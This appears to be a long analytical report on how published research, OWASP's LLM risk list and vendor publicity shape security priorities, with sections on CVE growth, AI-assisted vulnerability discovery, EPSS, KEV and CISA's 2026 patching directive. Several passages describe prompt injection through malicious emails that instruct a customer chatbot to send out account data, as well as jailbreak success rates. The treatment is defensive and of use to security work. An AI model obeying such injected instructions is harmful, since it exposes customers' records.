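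Some developers also use attacks from outside the published literature. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic took their jailbreaks mostly from bug bounty reports and expert testers, and say that earlier studies relied mainly on academic attacks. There is therefore good evidence that publications shape researchers' tests. It is much harder to find evidence that the resulting scores have changed which safeguards a company builds, and none of these papers links a score to such a decision.

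### Procurement checklists

A buyer could send every supplier a form asking how its product handles each of OWASP's ten risks. The supplier would have to answer for all ten, including any that couldn't affect that buyer. If a business customer sent the retailer this form, the two-person team might spend a day documenting protection against data poisoning, although the team has never trained a model.

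OWASP has made this kind of use easier. The 2026 edition has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's risk management framework. Invicti recommends the appendix to anyone who has to fit AI risks into an existing compliance programme. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products.

This is only a plausible mechanism so far. Neither OWASP nor Invicti gives an example of a buyer who rejected a product, or a supplier who moved staff, because of the list. A checklist could also be better than none. In 2020, one organisation that rented AI services told Kumar and colleagues that it expected the provider to make them robust.

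### Vendors and the press

Security companies have a reason to publicise attacks that their products address. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* comments on the new list, then ends with the company's own products. In OWASP's announcement, a co-founder of Zenity, another vendor, says the high rank of excessive agency (giving an AI system more power than it needs) shows companies "where to start". He may well be right, and the retailer's chatbot is a good example of the problem.

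Retelling can also make a finding sound firmer than it is. OWASP suggested that prompt injection has few recorded incidents because teams work hard to stop it, while Invicti tells readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working". Mend.io writes that, according to the incident record, the "most expensive" failures are those without an attacker. As Coker reported it, OWASP's point was that misinformation is common, which is not evidence of how much it costs. A team that read only the commentaries might base its budget on claims the data don't support.

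The best sign that publicity affects defenders is the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Kumar and colleagues suggest that companies feared poisoning because of Tay, and a financial technology company told them it worried about bad recommendations "like attack on Tay". But the company was reacting to news of an actual attack rather than to a research paper, and Kumar and colleagues don't report that it spent anything as a result.

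Press coverage has a more formal role in the MLCommons method. The designers can add an attack from outside the normal literature search if the security group agrees that it has had substantial coverage in reputable media, rapid uptake by practitioners, or interest from standards bodies. They document these attacks separately. The rule lets them respond quickly to a new threat, but it also lets publicity directly influence which attacks enter a test set meant to correct for publicity.

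### Three different errors

The complaint that defenders handle the literature badly can refer to three errors, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

Some defenders don't follow the literature at all. Many of the security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study assumed that popular machine learning toolkits already resisted attacks. Appel cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24 percent of practitioners hadn't heard of any of the common attacks it mentioned. A retailer with the same gap in knowledge might connect its chatbot to the customer database without knowing that an email can contain instructions for the chatbot. Reading a few good papers would help that retailer a great deal, so advising it to distrust attack research would harm it.

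Another error is to divide time among attacks in proportion to how often papers cover them. The papers that Iyer and colleagues collected covered jailbreaks almost four times as often as prompt injection. If the retailer divided its forty weekly hours in the same proportion, it would spend about 31.5 hours on jailbreaks and 8.5 on injection, although injection is the greater danger to its customers' records. The surveys provide little evidence that companies do this, but a team that measures its progress with a public test set is more likely to.

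A team can also choose the right attack to defend against but patch only the published version. The retailer might read about a malicious email in a paper, block its exact wording and close the ticket. The chatbot could still read instructions from strangers and send account data anywhere, so a differently worded email might succeed. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against most of the defences they attacked, which suggests that a narrow patch may do little against an attacker who adapts.

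In its 2026 advice, OWASP addresses this last problem by telling teams to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a developer following the list should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. A team that took this advice would be following a publication, but its work would also protect it against unpublished attacks.

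Blocking a known wording can still be a sensible stopgap. If the block takes an hour and changing the permissions takes two weeks, the retailer should add the block the same day and leave the ticket open. It could also record on each ticket what prompted the work, such as a paper, a customer's questionnaire, an incident or its own test. After a few months, those records would be better evidence of what directs the team's attention than any of these surveys.

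## How software vulnerability counts grew and what they measure

Defenders of ordinary software have had more published vulnerabilities than they can fix for much longer than defenders of AI have. The number of new entries in CVE, their shared list of vulnerabilities, more than doubled in a year, and people disagree about how much of that growth reflects danger.

### How a CVE comes to exist

Someone finds a flaw and reports it, usually to the company or project that makes the software. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) then decides whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. If it does, the CNA assigns a number and publishes a short record with the product, the affected versions, a description and at least one public reference. Several hundred organisations can do this, each for its own area. The research group Epoch AI (2026) lists 21 notable ones, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Some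 security companies number flaws in other people's products, and MITRE handles cases that no other CNA covers.

To assign a CVE, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) only has to judge that a report describes a real weakness, and it can rely largely on the reporter's account. A CVE does not require a victim or a working exploit. A software maker that disagrees can ask for a "disputed" label, but the entry usually stays on the list.

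Published exploit code would be weak proof anyway. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups between January and mid-August 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company's researchers rejected code repositories most often because they contained no exploit.

### Who gains from more entries

Researchers, scanner companies and AI companies all have reasons to want more CVE entries. Researchers can list CVEs as credits, scanner companies can advertise how many their products detect, and AI companies can use a long list of discoveries to promote their models.

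A software maker may want fewer entries because a long list makes its product look unsafe. Many makers are also the CNA for their own products, so they decide first whether a flaw receives a number. A careful maker that numbers every flaw can therefore look worse than a careless one that numbers few.

VulnCheck sells help with deciding which CVEs matter, so it benefits when the total is large and the dangerous part is small. It is also a CNA. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck itself had published 34 of the 495 CVEs it listed as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Most of the exploitation figures below come from VulnCheck, which has a stake in them, although that does not make them wrong.

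### Curl, Linux and the charge of inflation

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on a huge number of devices. In 2023 he found that someone had obtained a CVE for an old curl bug without telling his team. The bug was in an option that sets how long curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. If the option was set to an extremely large number, curl could wait for the wrong length of time. The curl team had fixed this years earlier as an ordinary bug, but the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. After Stenberg objected, the NVD lowered the score to 3.3, and a note was added to the entry saying that the bug's security impact was disputed.

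Stenberg also complained about reports written with AI. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports to curl were AI-written junk and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Curl later ended its paid bounty because poor reports, many of them AI-assisted, took too much work to sort, according to *Security Stagflation*, an essay from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. But Stenberg has praised researchers whose AI tools led to dozens of useful fixes. Most of those fixes were for ordinary bugs, which shows how much a vulnerability count depends on which bugs a project classes as vulnerabilities.

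The Linux kernel team, which maintains the core of the operating system, draws that line very differently. It became a CNA in February 2024 and then, as Epoch AI notes, assigned CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. The team reasons that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that often nobody can tell whether it is when they fix it. It therefore assigns a number to nearly every fix that could matter for security, and advises users to install complete updates rather than pick out single fixes.

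Stenberg's complaint and the kernel team's policy can be reconciled. Curl's developers can examine one option and say what happens when it fails. The kernel runs in phones, cars and data centres, so its developers can't know what a given bug would do in each of them. However, the combined total of the two projects' entries has no clear meaning, because curl's developers have checked for a security problem and the kernel's developers have often assumed one.

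The best defence of broad numbering is that a CVE is a name rather than a warning, so a researcher, a software maker and a customer can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Surplus entries take readers some time to sort through, but scanners and patching rules can miss a flaw that has no entry. When The Stack asked whether the high numbers made CVEs less useful, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity replied that users could easily filter out entries for platforms such as the website software WordPress, though he also wanted better data.

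Filtering out WordPress CVEs would be a mistake for anyone who runs WordPress. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that content management systems, which include WordPress, accounted for 163 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in early 2026. Many of the 163 involved small add-ons whose CVEs could easily look like padding. The retailer should filter CVEs by whether it runs the affected product, however obscure that product sounds.

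### A hundred thousand entries in 2026

On 13 November 2026, VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year so far. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, as the German site KIberblick reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Both counts already exceeded forecasts for the full year. The projection in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) was a third too low, and in late September experts still expected only 96,000 by the end of December.

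Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase in reported vulnerabilities to people searching for flaws with AI. The count has also grown because there is more software and because some open-source projects are getting serious security attention for the first time. According to the website Zero Day Clock, the CVE programme has also let more organisations issue numbers, so the same flaws now produce more entries.

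Defenders can't tell from the total whether people are finding old flaws faster or new code contains more flaws. If people are finding old flaws faster, the software is no weaker than it was and each fix makes it stronger, but attackers also learn where to look from the published flaws. If new code contains more flaws, the software people use is getting worse.

### Why two counts of exploited flaws differ

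Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. It reports 5,045 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the group saw 141 flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group saw exploitation of only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

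VulnCheck's share of exploited flaws for early 2026 was 1.4 percent, six times Google's share of one in 431. The difference comes almost entirely from the number of flaws counted as exploited. If Google's 141 exploited flaws are one in 431, its total is about 60,800 disclosures, close to the 57,883 CVEs that Zero Day Clock counted for the same eight months. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while the US government added 246 to its own, KEV, according to Edgescan's *What the 2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report Tells Us* (2026).

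The counts differ partly because VulnCheck includes every flaw for which it first found evidence of exploitation in the period, even if the CVE is years old. Google seems to count only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period, judging by *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the study. VulnCheck reported that 47.7 percent of its 884 flaws had 2025 CVE numbers. That leaves about 422, which is still more than three times Google's 127.

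Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what each group can see and what it accepts as evidence. Google relies on its own research and on public reports it considers reliable, and its Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in an earlier study that it may miss some cases. VulnCheck draws on many more sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw, and the most frequent was Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security. VulnCheck also runs canaries, vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them. The canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were in KEV.

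A recent case shows how far catalogues can diverge. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of CVEs for OpenEMR, free software for medical records. Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws on VulnCheck's canaries within 24 hours. The canaries recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days, but none of OpenEMR's flaws was in KEV by early December.

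Those thousand attacks came from 12 internet addresses, so perhaps from only a few people. VulnCheck set up the canaries around the time it published the flaws, so they can't show whether attackers already knew about the flaws. A break-in on a canary proves that someone is using an exploit, but not that a clinic has lost any records. VulnCheck's count is therefore more useful as an early warning, while a count based on investigated break-ins would measure losses better.

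Zero Day Clock advises against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. It argues that assigning CVE numbers more widely raised the number of CVEs but not the number of flaws in catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities. Garrity's data suggest otherwise, because the number of exploited flaws rose markedly from 2024, an increase he links to WordPress security companies issuing many more CVEs. Wider numbering can raise both counts because a flaw needs a CVE number to appear in a catalogue of exploited CVEs.

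### A small share of a larger total

If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. For example, 1.4 percent of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400. A low share is therefore not evidence that the growth is harmless, although people sometimes cite it as such.

If the total number of disclosed flaws rises and the share that need fast action holds steady, the patching burden rises too. The burden stays flat only if that share falls as fast as the total grows. The 66,000 forecast seems not to account for this. Help Net Security summarised it as saying that the burden would stay flat because the share had held steady.

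VulnCheck's share fell from a peak of 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023 to 1.9 percent in early 2025 and 1.4 percent in early 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). In that last half-year, the number of new CVEs grew by 45 percent but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10 percent. This difference is good evidence that most of the additional entries had not led to attacks by then.

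Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, about 0.26 percent of that year's CVEs, and the share had hardly changed by 2026. But the monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.5 to 18, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Most of the increase came from n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after the maker has published a fix. Google suggested that attackers may be using AI to work out exploits from published fixes. Exploited zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists, rose from eight a month to 11, though August alone had 22.

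The number of disclosures that Google's group rated high-risk also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). They were still only 3 percent of the total, but that share again doesn't show how much their number grew.

Both shares may also rise later, because attackers haven't had time to use the newest flaws. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, but flaws published in August had at most a month before Google's study ended. A fair comparison would follow each year's CVEs for the same length of time. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws in early 2026 with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is the best evidence that early exploitation has not grown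 along with the list, although it covers only the months before the steepest rise.

Suppose one CVE in 500 concerns software the retailer runs, and 1.4 percent of those are exploited. In 2025 the retailer would have had about 96 entries to check, one or two of them exploited. If the annual count roughly doubled to 100,000, it would have 200 to check, about three of them exploited. At half an hour each, checking would take 100 hours instead of 48, mostly for flaws that nobody exploits.

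Customers may have less work when many fixes arrive together. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a report that found software makers were fixing more flaws per release but not releasing updates more often. Installing an update takes about as long whether it fixes five flaws or fifty, so teams that install every update promptly would notice the growth less than teams that assess each CVE separately. The extra work falls mainly on developers, who must write the fixes.

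### Flaws found by AI

In July 2026, Garrity checked 1,061 CVEs that he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent for all flaws. He found no evidence in the data that attackers are more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than other flaws.

However, 14 cases are too few to rule it out, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3 percent is the share of a fixed group of flaws that were exploited, while the 1.4 percent is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of new CVEs. If Garrity had looked only at the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, the overall rate might have been well below 1.4 percent, and the AI-found flaws might have looked more attractive to attackers.

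Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at important infrastructure. In one case, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. Google called such exploitation an early indicator rather than an established trend.

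### More reports than anyone can process

The NVD adds details to CVE records, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST, which runs the NVD, used to aim to do this for every record. CVE submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. NIST completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that dated from early 2024 (NIST, 2026).

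On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw it lists. It now gives priority to flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm, including those in KEV and those in critical software. It still lists the others, but as "lowest priority", with no date for analysis. It moved most of the old backlog into a similar category. Disclosures have increased since then. Google counted 10,740 in August, and at its 2025 pace NIST would complete about 3,500 entries a month, a third of that number.

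NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA has provided one, so readers lose a second opinion, such as the NVD's lower score for EchoLeak. The NVD's score isn't always better, and in curl's case it was the bad one. But without it, a software maker that understates its own flaws is less likely to be contradicted. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws and lets users request an analysis by email, but this only helps teams that already suspect a flaw matters.

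Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer still. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by 2 November with the 217 marked as fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure".

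Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is unfair, because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. The 37,966 were candidates produced by a model. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed 5,087, and the 217 fixes were about 4 percent of those. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also found that part of VulnCheck's criticism relied on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers, and adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

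The ledger was probably also out of date, since VulnCheck had by then traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, two of which had been exploited. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes by the end of November. About seven of every eight disclosed flaws still had no confirmed fix.

Checking vulnerability reports still takes considerable work, even though finding flaws now takes little. Anthropic also offers open-source projects a scanner that leaves more of the checking to them. By November, curl had published 34 of the scanner's reports. Its developers had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. The reviewers' 94 percent figure for Glasswing therefore shouldn't be applied to reports that nobody has checked. However, curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs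 in the world and may have few serious flaws left.

Delay also carries a risk, because attackers could find the same flaws. Between early September and early November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670, which suggests that other people were already finding them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Users will learn sooner that they are exposed, but if maintainers can't fix a serious flaw within 30 days, attackers will be able to read about it before it is fixed.

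### What carries over to attacks on AI

The number of attack findings, like the number of CVEs, partly measures how hard people are looking and how easily they can publish. It can double without AI systems becoming weaker. If attackers use only a small share of published attacks, that is no more reassuring for AI than for software, because the number they use can still grow. Both fields also have too few people to check reports.

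The comparison fails because a CVE record and a jailbreak finding give a defender different information. A CVE record normally lists a product and its affected versions, so the retailer can check its own version and know within minutes whether it needs a fix. A jailbreak has no version number to check. It may work on several companies' models, at a different rate on each, and stop working after an unannounced update. The retailer can only test it repeatedly and measure the percentage of attempts that succeed.

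A fix is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. A patch can permanently remove the faulty code, but training a model to refuse a jailbreak may only lower its success rate, for example from 40 percent to 2 percent, and a new wording may raise it again. Anthropic can mark a software flaw as fixed in its ledger, but a similar ledger for jailbreaks would need to state which wordings the developer tested, on which model and how many times.

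The exploited share has no firm denominator without a clear rule for what counts as one attack. Suppose criminals used one of the 36 versions of a jailbreak that Maple and colleagues tested. Counting all the versions as one attack would make the exploited share 100 percent, while counting each separately would make it about 3 percent. CNAs also disagree about what counts as one vulnerability, but they have written rules and a shared list to work from.

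Exploitation is also harder to see in AI systems than in ordinary software. VulnCheck can put a vulnerable server online and record who breaks in, but a jailbreak takes place in a conversation that usually only the user and the AI company can read. Indirect prompt injection is a partial exception, since a company could connect a test chatbot to a decoy inbox and wait for malicious emails.

The software around a model fits the CVE system much better. Google's group tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for building agents. It had confirmed exploitation of only a handful. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of the year, so the two counts differ here too. Flaws in hosted services often never get a CVE, because the provider can fix them without any action by customers.

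The retailer can therefore handle part of its AI backlog the way it handles other software vulnerabilities. If a new CVE affects a package such as LiteLLM, the team can check which version it runs and install the update. For a paper about attacks through malicious emails, the team has to test its own chatbot. If the attack works, there may be no update to install, and the team may only be able to remove some of the chatbot's permissions.

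## How software defenders came to rank flaws by exploitation

For a long time, security teams usually fixed the flaws with the highest severity scores first. They have gradually moved towards prioritizing the flaws that attackers use or seem likely to use, and in June 2026 the US government required its civilian agencies to do this.

### What a CVSS score leaves out

Scoring a flaw with CVSS means answering a fixed set of questions about it. Some cover how hard the attack is, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, needs an account first or has to get a victim to click on something. The rest cover whether the attacker could do damage by reading data, changing it or making the system unavailable. A formula turns the answers into a single number, the base score.

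These questions don't cover whether anyone is using the flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, points out that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. CVSS has optional parts that account for known exploitation and the customer's own environment, but public databases generally publish only the base score.

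The scores also bunch together, because each question has only a few possible answers. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) examined 15,141 CVEs from the first quarter of 2026. Of these, 169 scored above 9.8 and 1,434 scored exactly 9.8. A team with time for the top 5 percent, or 758 flaws, would have had to choose 589 of them from the 1,434 tied at 9.8.

Security standards and government directives turned severity scores into patching requirements. According to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018), PCI DSS, the worldwide security standard for payment card systems, required patches for flaws that scored 4 or higher. A 2019 US directive, BOD 19-02, gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Scores are a convenient basis for rules because nearly every CVE has one and an auditor can check it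 without knowing anything about the organisation.

### Does severity predict attacks?

In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested the policy of fixing high-scoring flaws first. They borrowed a method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. The doctors compared smoking rates among patients with the disease and similar patients without it. Allodi and Massacci compared how often flaws that attackers had exploited and similar flaws that they had not exploited had high scores.

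Suppose a comparison found that 90 of 100 exploited flaws had high scores, as did 88 of 100 similar, unexploited flaws. The score would be almost useless for predicting which flaws attackers choose, even though most exploited flaws scored high.

Allodi and Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. A published proof-of-concept exploit was a significantly better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was the best. So for ordinary software, a published exploit is some evidence that attackers use the flaw, perhaps because they copy published exploits or because researchers and attackers prefer the same targets. However, the study used an older version of CVSS and could count only recorded attacks.

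### Coverage and efficiency

Defenders can use two measures to compare ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage (called recall in statistics) is the share of exploited flaws that get fixed, and efficiency (called precision) is the share of fixed flaws that were exploited.

coverage = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all flaws fixed

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 140 of them.

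| How the company chooses | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5,000 | 70 | 50% | 1.4% |
| High severity score | 5,000 | 110 | 79% | 2.2% |
| Predicted exploitation | 500 | 100 | 71% | 20% |

Choosing flaws by severity catches ten more exploited flaws than choosing by prediction, but it requires 4,500 more fixes, or 450 for each additional exploited flaw. If each fix took an hour, the retailer's team, which has forty hours a week, would need 12.5 weeks to fix the flaws chosen by prediction and nearly two and a half years to fix those chosen by severity.

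Either measure is easy to maximise alone. Fixing all 10,000 flaws gives 100 percent coverage, and fixing a single flaw that is already under attack gives 100 percent efficiency. Neither measure accounts for harm. If one of the ten additional flaws exposed the whole customer file, while the other 100 only let vandals change a web page, the short list would be the worse choice. Severity therefore still matters, although it predicts attacks poorly.

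### How well EPSS predicts

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, owns EPSS, and the company Empirical Security maintains the model. FIRST began publishing daily scores in January 2021. The first version used 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, while the third used about 1,500. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists inputs including the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metric values, online mentions and public exploit code.

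Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS version 4 with a policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or higher on CVSS. The CVSS policy selected 50.7 percent of all scored CVEs and covered 74.6 percent of those exploited in the following 30 days. About 6 percent of the CVEs it selected were exploited in that period. EPSS reached about the same coverage by selecting 6 percent of CVEs, and 47 percent of those were exploited.

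By these figures, choosing CVEs by severity did better than chance, since a random 50.7 percent of CVEs would have covered about 50.7 percent of the exploited ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Allodi and Massacci. They compared flaws with similar characteristics, which removed some of the differences that could make a severity score look useful.

EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* scores both versions on how well they rank exploited flaws above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23 percent. The scores are not percentages of correct predictions. The announcement gives no coverage or efficiency for version 5, so the 47 percent applies only to version 4.

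All these figures come from a company that sells support for EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran their own test of version 4. They reconstructed each CVE's scores from 30 days after its publication and left out flaws already in KEV. They then selected 5 percent of the remaining flaws by CVSS and 5 percent by EPSS, and checked which flaws the US government added to KEV in the next 180 days.

Among CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025, the list ranked by EPSS included 16 of the 40 that were added to KEV, and the list ranked by CVSS included 5. Breaking the ties at 9.8 differently could have raised the CVSS count to 9 at most. In the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included 4 of 11 and the EPSS list included 3, but the CVSS count could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken. Eleven cases are too few to show that EPSS has got worse. Over both periods,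 the EPSS list included 19 of 51 and the CVSS list included 9, while 27 were on neither list.

The efficiency of EPSS in the 2025 test was 0.83 percent, far below 47 percent. Much of the gap comes from what counts as exploited. Empirical Security has evidence of exploitation activity against about 12,000 flaws a month, while KEV listed 1,484 in total at the end of 2025. Empirical Security also tested EPSS on CVEs of every age. Attackers have probably been using many of the older ones for years, which makes their exploitation easy to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo made the test harder by using only new flaws and removing those already known to be exploited. A buyer who reads that a product is "47 percent efficient" should ask which flaws the seller tested and what evidence of exploitation it accepted.

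Outsiders can grade the predictions, but they can't fully check how the model makes them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its code. CERT/CC had raised similar concerns about version 2.

### KEV and SSVC

CISA's *BOD 22-01* created KEV in November 2021 and required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a due date. To be eligible, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) reports that CISA removed one entry in 2025 because the evidence was insufficient.

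The catalogue covers about half a percent of all CVEs, so a team can realistically check all of it. But a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, because CISA updates the catalogue by hand, usually on US working days. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that a flaw exploited at a weekend can take two or three days to appear.

KEV and EPSS work well together. Empirical Security quotes and endorses Anthropic's advice to patch everything in KEV first and then every flaw above a chosen EPSS probability. But it warns that most guidance understates the difficulty of the next step, accounting for an organisation's own circumstances. EPSS scores don't reflect whether the retailer runs a vulnerable package on its public website or on a test machine.

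SSVC addresses that problem by basing priority on the setting as well as the flaw. CERT/CC began developing it in 2019 as an alternative to CVSS. CISA's version, for government bodies and critical infrastructure, gives results ranging from "Track" (monitor the flaw) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible).

A decision tree lets a team see which answer made a flaw urgent, which is hard to tell from a score such as 7.4. However, a tree with four possible results produces ties. If 300 flaws end up under "Act", the team still needs a way to decide which to fix first.

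### The directive of June 2026

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies dated 10 June, puts these ideas into one set of deadlines. CISA (2026) describes it as a way of harmonising and improving the severity-based directive of 2019 and the KEV directive of 2021. An agency answers four questions about each flaw:

- Exposure: can outsiders reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
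- KEV status: does the flaw appear in the KEV catalogue?
- Automation: can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Technical impact: would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out the exposure of its own systems. CVSS scores and EPSS probabilities are not direct inputs.

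Four yes-or-no answers make 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each:

| System and flaw | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |
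| Not exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, not in KEV | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

The directive calls this investigation forensic triage, a check for signs that an attacker has already got in. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, CISA recommends preserving evidence such as the contents of memory before patching, and finishing a report within 72 hours of the flaw being added to KEV.

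The directive doesn't bind private companies, but the retailer could use its table to set deadlines. If a flaw in the software behind the chatbot isn't in KEV but gives attackers total control through an attack they can automate, the retailer would have three days to fix it on a public server and 60 days on an internal one. Inside Privacy notes that the deadlines change with the facts, so taking a system off the internet can give the retailer more time.

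The table also shows that the government will let a flaw that could give an attacker total control go unfixed until the next major upgrade if it is not in KEV, not exposed and not automatable. A policy based on severity alone might have required an urgent fix for the same flaw.

IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the short deadlines unusually aggressive, says most mature companies allow more time, and points out that weekends and holidays count towards the deadlines. There are no results to judge yet. Agencies must begin following the timelines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP is applying matching rules to cloud providers and tells them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

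### Evidence that arrives after the first victims

The main objection to ranking flaws by exploitation is that somebody has to be attacked before there is any evidence. If AI lets attackers build exploits faster, they may reach more victims before defenders are warned. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, security leaders disagree about EPSS for this reason, and some call it obsolete because it relies on lagging data.

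Google's threat researchers measure the average time between a patch and the first exploitation. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reported, and the researchers estimate −7 days for 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released.

An average can be negative even when most patches come in time. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 130 days before its patch, the average would be −8.5 days, although prompt patching could have protected customers from nine of the ten. The −7-day average is good evidence that early attacks are a serious problem, but it doesn't mean defenders are usually a week late.

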